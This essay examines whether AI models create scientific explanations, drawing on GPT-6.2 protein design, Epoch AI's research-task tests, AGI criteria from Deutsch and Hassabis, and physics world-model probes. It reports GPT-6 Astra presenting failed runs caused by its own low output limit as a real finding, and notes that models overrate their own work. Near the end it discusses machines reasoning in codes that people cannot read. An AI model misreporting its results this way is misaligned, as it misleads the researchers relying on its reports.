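Until recently, only specialised models like these did well at designing proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported that the company's general-purpose language models can do it by reasoning and writing code. The aim was to design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target. One target was PD-L1, a protein that some cancer cells use to hide from the immune system. A binder that covers PD-L1 could help to expose those cells.

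In the first experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the shapes of five target proteins and marked where a binder should attach. The model wrote programs that designed the binders' shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose amino acids that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped select which designs to make. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and found signs of binding in 35, or 10.9 per cent.

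In other experiments GPT-6.2 chose the amino acids itself, starting from proteins that already bound their targets. The figures below come from two news reports, 羅's *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new binders for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Sequences for binders of MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
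| Sequences for binders of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Sequences for binders of PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Binding loops of six nanobodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The 11 per cent is the more impressive result, although it is the lowest figure in the table, because a new shape has to be designed without starting from a protein that already works, as a redesign does. A protein chosen at random would almost never bind, and a few years ago researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find a handful that did. At a rate of 10.9 per cent, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds.

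That average hides large differences between the targets. 羅 reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate was 28 per cent for IL-17A and under 2 per cent for TrkA. A laboratory that tested 20 designs for TrkA would then have about a one in four chance of at least one success.

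Specialised models still do better. 凤凰网 compares the 10.9 per cent with the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a program for designing protein shapes. In June 2026 the research organisation Biohub announced that it had used ESMFold2 to design binders for five targets. ESMFold2 is built on a model that learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) gives success rates of 36 to 88 per cent for Biohub's small binders. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the teams chose different sets of targets and laboratories differ in how strong a signal they count as binding. But even Biohub's lowest rate is more than three times the 10.9 per cent.

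OpenAI also reported that its latest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computer test of protein design, with 43.7 per cent of its designs meeting the standard against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion. There is good reason to wait for laboratory results before drawing conclusions. OpenAI wrote in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, that such computer tests are often of limited value because a better score may not make a model more useful in practice.

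The 11 per cent also reflects the whole procedure, not just GPT-6.2. SolubleMPNN and the models that helped choose the candidates may have compensated for some mediocre shapes or eliminated some good ones. Measuring GPT-6.2's own contribution would require putting shapes from another source through the same steps and comparing the results.

Although these proteins bind to their targets, nobody has yet shown that they avoid binding to other targets, last long enough to be useful, or affect cells. Biohub's researchers have gone further by showing that their binders for PD-L1 restored signalling in immune cells, which is what a drug against that target is supposed to do.

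GPT-6.2's approach to designing a binder for IL-7Rα is the most interesting detail for understanding how machines create knowledge. It first suggested a way the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to search for shapes and amino acids that would allow it. The suggestion was a conjecture about why a design should bind, which AlphaFold never offers. The laboratory tested whether the designs bound, but not whether they bound for the suggested reason. A design can work by accident if the two proteins touch at a different place from the one intended. Someone would have to measure the shape of the bound pair to find out.

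### Can AI do Epoch AI's job?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether models could do its staff's work. This research involves no laboratory work, but it includes choosing a question, planning and running an experiment, and deciding what the result means. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the first round, in October. Graders held the models to the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

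The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the models came up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

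That is a serious mistake for a scientist. Anyone can set a limit too low, but an odd result like 22 per cent of runs with no answer should make an experimenter suspect the equipment first. Astronomers also had to consider faulty equipment when Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did as well as a contractor. But in the research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

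The models did poorly at both halves of Popper's cycle. Recycling ideas produces poor conjectures, and sticking with a first attempt skips error elimination. Their preference for their own work may be the worst of these faults, because extra time wouldn't fix it. A model could make 50 attempts and keep the best one if it rated its work accurately, but it has no reason to make a second attempt when it overrates the first.

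The tasks all came from one organisation, and its staff set the standard, so a physicist or a biologist might have found different weaknesses. The tests have an advantage over most benchmarks because the graders knew from experience what good work of this kind looks like.

### Is criticism the weaker half?

In 2023 a team in Berkeley described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that planned recipes for solid materials, mixed and heated the powders with robots, and used software to identify the products from the way they scattered X-rays. The team reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. The robots had carried out the chemistry, and the problem was in interpreting the results. In about two thirds of the claimed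 successes, the group thought, the atoms were probably arranged less regularly than the A-Lab's analysis had indicated, which would make many of the products materials that chemists already knew.

Other evidence, however, suggests that machines are better at criticism than at conjecture. A Claude model found a weakness in HAWK that cryptographers had missed for two years, and two companies' systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both were successes of criticism. In reinforcement learning studies by Zhang and Zhu and their colleagues, training improved the models' recovery from mistakes more than their choice of next step. Epoch's complaint that models reuse existing ideas is also about conjecture.

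These findings fit together because machines are good at catching mistakes that make something fail, but much worse at questioning results that look normal, which experimenters have to do all the time. An attack on a signature scheme either recovers the key or fails, and a program either runs or crashes. GPT-6 Astra's experiment gave no such signal. The program ran and produced numbers, and only someone who asked whether they made sense would have noticed a problem. The A-Lab's software likewise returned an answer for each sample.

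Better criticism is especially valuable where experiments are expensive. Suppose a model produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and a laboratory can test only 20 (the figures are invented). Testing 20 at random would find 0.2 good ideas on average. If the model first reviewed its ideas and passed 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad, 8 good ideas would remain among 107, and 20 tests would find about 1.5. If it passed only 5 per cent of the bad ideas, 20 tests would find about 2.8. Doubling the number of good ideas in the original 1,000, without improving the criticism, would have about the same effect.

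So halving the critic's errors helps about as much as doubling the supply of good ideas, and which is easier depends on the field. In drug repurposing, the candidates come from a list of existing drugs, so nearly all the gain has to come from better criticism. Better criticism alone would not have solved a problem like Mercury's orbit, where the right idea wasn't on anyone's list.

A model's bias toward its own work also does more harm in some setups than in others. In Co-Scientist's tournament, the same model writes all the hypotheses, so a general bias needn't favour one over another. It could still lead the system to rank a scientist's better idea below its own, or to recommend an experiment when none of its hypotheses is worth testing.

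## What would show that a machine creates explanations?

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a hypothetical achievement by a future model, GPT-8, would convince him that a machine had general intelligence. Altman imagined that GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory, and "could tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

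Altman had specified that the answer would still look like ordinary language model output, so Deutsch doesn't treat the way language models work as a reason to rule them out. He objects that none has yet created an explanation.

Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of subjects. This objection matters if AGI means matching people at most tasks, but it matters less on Deutsch's definition, since a physicist can create explanations without being good at unrelated tasks.

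It would also be hard to tell whether GPT-8 had succeeded. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest collider reaches, so they might have to judge the theory mostly by argument. They would ask whether it agrees with both older theories where those work, whether it removes the contradiction between them, and whether its details could easily have been different. They have argued about string theory this way for four decades without agreeing.

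### A history instead of a test

Deutsch later put more weight on the story than on the solution. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he argues that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software. He says we know people have it because we can tell their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning given motivations into actions. He still accepts Altman's imaginary case as convincing evidence.

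A good reason to prefer a history of choosing problems to a test is that engineers can train a system to pass a published test, and a pass is then weaker evidence of what else the system can do. But if such a history is the standard, it should apply to people and machines alike, which is difficult to do.

People often work on problems that someone else chose. Le Verrier took up the motion of Uranus because François Arago, the head of the Paris Observatory, urged him to, and that doesn't diminish the discovery of Neptune. So we can't discount a machine's work merely because Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis or because Impagliazzo and Paturi had stated the conjecture about 3-SAT. Deutsch could reply that Le Verrier was free to refuse and chose other problems at other times. That is a fair difference, but checking whether a machine has the same freedom would require observing it for years,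 and companies replace their models every few months.

The story itself may also be false. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical and the shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found something similar when they examined the inner workings of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

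Investigators can check a machine's account of how it reached a theory better than they can check a person's. Historians have Einstein's notebook from 1912 and 1913, in which he wrote down something close to the right equations for general relativity and then gave them up, but they can't rerun his work without the notebook. With a model, engineers can keep every draft, delete the idea that led to the breakthrough according to its account, and restart the model from that point to see whether it still produces the theory.

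Most people have made no breakthrough that they could tell a story about. Deutsch still counts them as universal explainers, partly because they have the same kind of brain as people who have made one. By the same reasoning, if one copy of a model passed, every copy would count. He also thinks that understanding an old theory takes some creativity, because ordinary learners have to guess what their teachers mean. To give machines the same credit, we would need to know which ideas are new to them, which is hard with a language model because it was trained on text about nearly everything.

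The ability to choose problems can be at least partly measured. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a program that generates research questions from papers published before a certain date and scores them by what scientists worked on over the next five years. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which tries the method on astronomy, controls which papers the program can look up, but treats what the model may remember from training as an unsolved problem. The score also rewards predicting which topics will be popular. Gregor Mendel published his account of heredity in 1866, and biologists ignored it until 1900, so his question would have scored close to zero.

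### Hassabis and the model from 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a standard that depends less on motives. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he thinks a machine should come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve an equation or prove an existing conjecture. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet that standard, because Riemann came up with the conjecture.

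Producing some kinds of conjecture is not so hard. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions two older programs, Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine, that generated conjectures in graph theory and number theory. The paper sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. It lists examples from AI for the first two kinds but only a question mark for the third. Hassabis presumably wants a discovery of the third kind.

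Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes a test that Demis Hassabis proposed in February 2026. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it AGI.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because the training data would include two of Einstein's key papers. In 1907 he published his starting point, the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, and in 1911 he used it to calculate that gravity bends light. A 1906 cutoff would also test whether the model could come up with that first idea.

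Passing the test would be very strong evidence that the system can create explanations, but failing it would show little, since every physicist except Einstein also failed or at best came close.

### Keeping the future out

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that models playing a role from the past interrupted up to 20 per cent of their answers with disclaimers. If a model writes that it is unfamiliar with something "as of 1914", the disclaimer shows that the model has information about it.

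*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a known theorem from a model, along with everything that would lead straight back to it, and then using a proof checker to test whether the model can derive the theorem again from more basic tools. That might work for a theorem, but to do the same with general relativity, engineers would have to remove most of modern cosmology, the workings of satellite navigation and many biographies, and no proof checker could check the result.

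Researchers can also disguise the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual terms, so that a model can't simply recite the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much difference a disguise can make. A model with 20 billion weights judged 12 times for each episode which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation, a new account of what the existing results mean. Guessing would have been right half the time.

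| Episode | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model still succeeded on relativity when the names were disguised, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever v is called. On the other episodes it did no better than chance without the names, which suggests that it had been remembering history. But it also did much better with names on the two invented episodes, which it presumably couldn't remember. Words like "dust" and "aether" indicate what a theory is about, and a physicist who saw only relabelled symbols might struggle too. The task was also only to recognise a reinterpretation, which is easier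 than thinking of one.

The remaining option is to train a model from scratch on old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) presented a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English texts published before 1931. They wrote a filter to catch anachronisms, since a library may misdate a book or an old book may have a modern introduction. They also avoided the best modern software for transcribing scanned pages, because it sometimes inserted modern facts. The filter still missed some later material, so talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

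*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 events from the years 1700 to 2025. Descriptions of events after 1913 should be harder for the model to predict than descriptions of earlier ones, and it shouldn't be able to answer questions about the later events. These are sensible checks on a whole collection of texts, but a single page from a later physics textbook could spoil a test on relativity without changing the averages.

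### What the models from the past came up with

So far machines have made no great discovery. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea Einstein published in 1905. But it did not develop the suggestion, and it mostly imitated the language of old physics books. It also failed with gravity, even though Hla had already done part of the work by giving it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

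Talkie's best result is in programming, a subject that didn't exist in 1930. Levine and his colleagues showed it a few examples of Python code, including a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie then changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that decodes the message. This is quite possibly a real discovery, though a tiny one. All its correct programs were about that simple, and it had 100 attempts at each problem.

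Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the failures have a deeper cause. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he grants that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises, but argues that it is "structurally incapable" of inventing them. Einstein had hardly any data that Newton's theory couldn't account for, so he can't have found the premises by generalising from observations or looking for a shorter description of them. He needed abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for guessing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Zahavy suggests that machines would first need realistic simulations of the physical world to reason about.

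"Structurally incapable" is too strong, though Popper would agree about where the difficulty lies. Language models often propose explanations, as GPT-6.2 did when it suggested how a protein might bind to its target. 张 also reports that the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan thinks the AI that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May made a real conceptual advance, because it introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. This looks more like a difference of degree than a structural incapacity.

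Models trained on old text are too weak to settle the question. Levine and colleagues expect that a model trained on over a trillion words and word fragments of old text would match the original ChatGPT of 2022, which was nowhere near able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The models that can do such things have been trained on many accounts of relativity. But a lack of training text can't be the whole problem. Talkie was trained on 260 billion words and fragments, which would take a person more than 3,000 years to read, and Einstein developed relativity after reading far less.

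### Good orbits, nonsensical forces

Prediction is much easier to test than explanation, and a system may predict well without having an explanation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a small transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

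Kepler could predict orbits too, but Newton's law of force also explained tides and falling apples. To test whether the model had learned a law like Newton's, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner that sees only a few examples of something new has to fill in the rest, and how it does so reveals its assumptions.

One test uses the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a few labelled games. A model that has learned to represent positions should then give the same label to two games that reached the same position by different moves. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Yet nearly all the moves the trained model suggested were legal. It seemed to track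 which moves were allowed next rather than the whole board.

The researchers gave the model a few examples of the gravitational force on each planet and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it further on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used another program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. The true law is that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one group of solar systems, the best fit was a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and for each of four other groups it was a different, equally nonsensical formula.

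Part of this test may have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model given only positions has little chance of inferring it. The program that the researchers used for comparison recovered Newton's law, but they had given it the masses. However, distance can be calculated from the positions, and three of the model's five formulas still omit it.

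Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found why a model like this fails and partly fixed it. Vafa's model had divided space into 7,000 strips in each direction and treated them as unrelated words, so it had to learn from scratch that strip 12 is next to strip 13. When Liu's team gave a model ordinary coordinates, and added some noise during training to teach it to recover from small errors, it predicted orbits better. But it still didn't calculate forces. The team found the dimensions of an ellipse inside the network, so it was fitting a curve to the past positions and continuing it, much as Kepler might have.

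They then gave the model only the last two positions. Two points don't determine an ellipse, but with Newton's law they are enough to predict the next position. For example, in suitable units, a planet orbiting a sun at (0, 0) might move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would move the same distance again in the same direction and reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.040 towards the sun, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is on its circular orbit. The model given two positions represented the force almost perfectly (a correlation measure, R², of 0.999, against about 0.9 for the model given 100).

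However, the model with the ellipse made more accurate predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. The researchers also knew in advance that two positions would be enough and that they should look for a force. The network didn't output a law, and the researchers didn't test, as Vafa's probe does, whether it would use the force on a new kind of problem.

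Much stronger systems show a similar gap. *EurekaBench* (2026) gave seven AI agents 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. The agents had to propose mechanisms to explain observations, and experts had listed 306 insights that good mechanisms should support. The agents' mechanisms predicted the data better than the human scientists' did but supported far fewer of the insights. The agents tended to fixate on making their predictions more accurate.

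### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying actions and watching what changes. In an invented example, a player's blue square vanishes when it touches a red one. The player might guess that red is deadly or that time ran out, and could find out which by waiting next to the red square without touching it.

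That is Popper's cycle on a small scale. People could solve every game, but at first the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, which ARC Prize verified. These results show that language models can form and test a theory of an unfamiliar world, at least one this simple.

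The adapted setup raised the same model's score by nearly 30 points. We can't tell from the score alone whether the standard setup had been hiding an ability the model already had, as a player with no notepad might do badly at a long game, or whether the people who adapted the setup supplied some of the ability.

Each game also has an answer that its designer knows and that ordinary people can find, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model can create explanations that nobody has thought of. The games also give immediate feedback on every guess, which researchers studying dark matter don't get. In the same month, neither of these two models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its research tasks, which give no immediate sign that an idea is bad.

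A player can also win without explaining anything. Like the model that predicted orbits, it might rely on habits that happen to suit the game. Testers could check for this by changing one rule and asking the player, before it plays again, what else would change. A player that understood the game could answer, but one that had only learned what to press would have to play again to find out.

### Must anyone understand it?

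A machine might also pass all of these tests with a theory that no person can follow. Shalyt and colleagues take this possibility seriously. When researchers train programs to cooperate, the programs sometimes drift from ordinary language towards a code of their own, and some language models now do part of their reasoning in numbers instead of words. Machines might develop a new kind of mathematics that they can explain to one another but not to us, and waiting for people to understand it might only slow them down.

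Neither Popper's definition of objective knowledge nor Deutsch's definition of an explanation mentions a reader. Mendel's paper explained heredity throughout the 34 years in which biologists ignored it, although Mendel himself understood it. A program that prints every possible string of characters would eventually print a correct theory of quantum gravity too, but it couldn't distinguish the theory from the other strings. Something has to recognise the theory by what it explains, and it seems that a machine could do this.

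The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede also require that people be able to share and understand a proof, which would rule out a theory that only machines can read. But it isn't clear how many people must understand a proof, or how much of it each must understand. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups across hundreds of articles, and probably none of them ever had all of it in mind. If understanding can be divided among 100 people who trust one another's work, someone could argue that it can also be divided between people and machines.

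If nobody can read a theory, it is hard to tell whether it explains anything or only predicts well. Shalyt and colleagues suggest measuring how much the theory compresses what it predicts, but a short description, like Hall's exponent, needn't explain anything. Changing details to see whether the theory still works is also unreliable. Lean would have rejected the first, unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis if someone had changed almost any line, yet a far shorter version proves the same theorems.

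A better method would use a second machine that has never seen the data. The first machine would send it the theory in whatever code they share, and people would then ask the second machine about cases the first was never asked about, including what would happen if some part of the world were different. A list of predictions wouldn't help much with those questions, so if the second machine answered them well, the message probably contained an explanation, even though the people asking couldn't read it.

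People would still lose something if they couldn't read the theories machines produced. Shalyt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory dealing only with inputs and outputs gives critics no "conceptual handles". When its predictions fail, people can adjust it but can't say which idea was wrong. A theory that only machines can read would leave people in the same position, even if machines could criticize its individual ideas. People could test its predictions but would have to leave the arguments about it to machines, and Epoch AI found that current models prefer their own work to better work by people. Using models from several companies as critics would help, provided that the companies hadn't all trained them in the same way.
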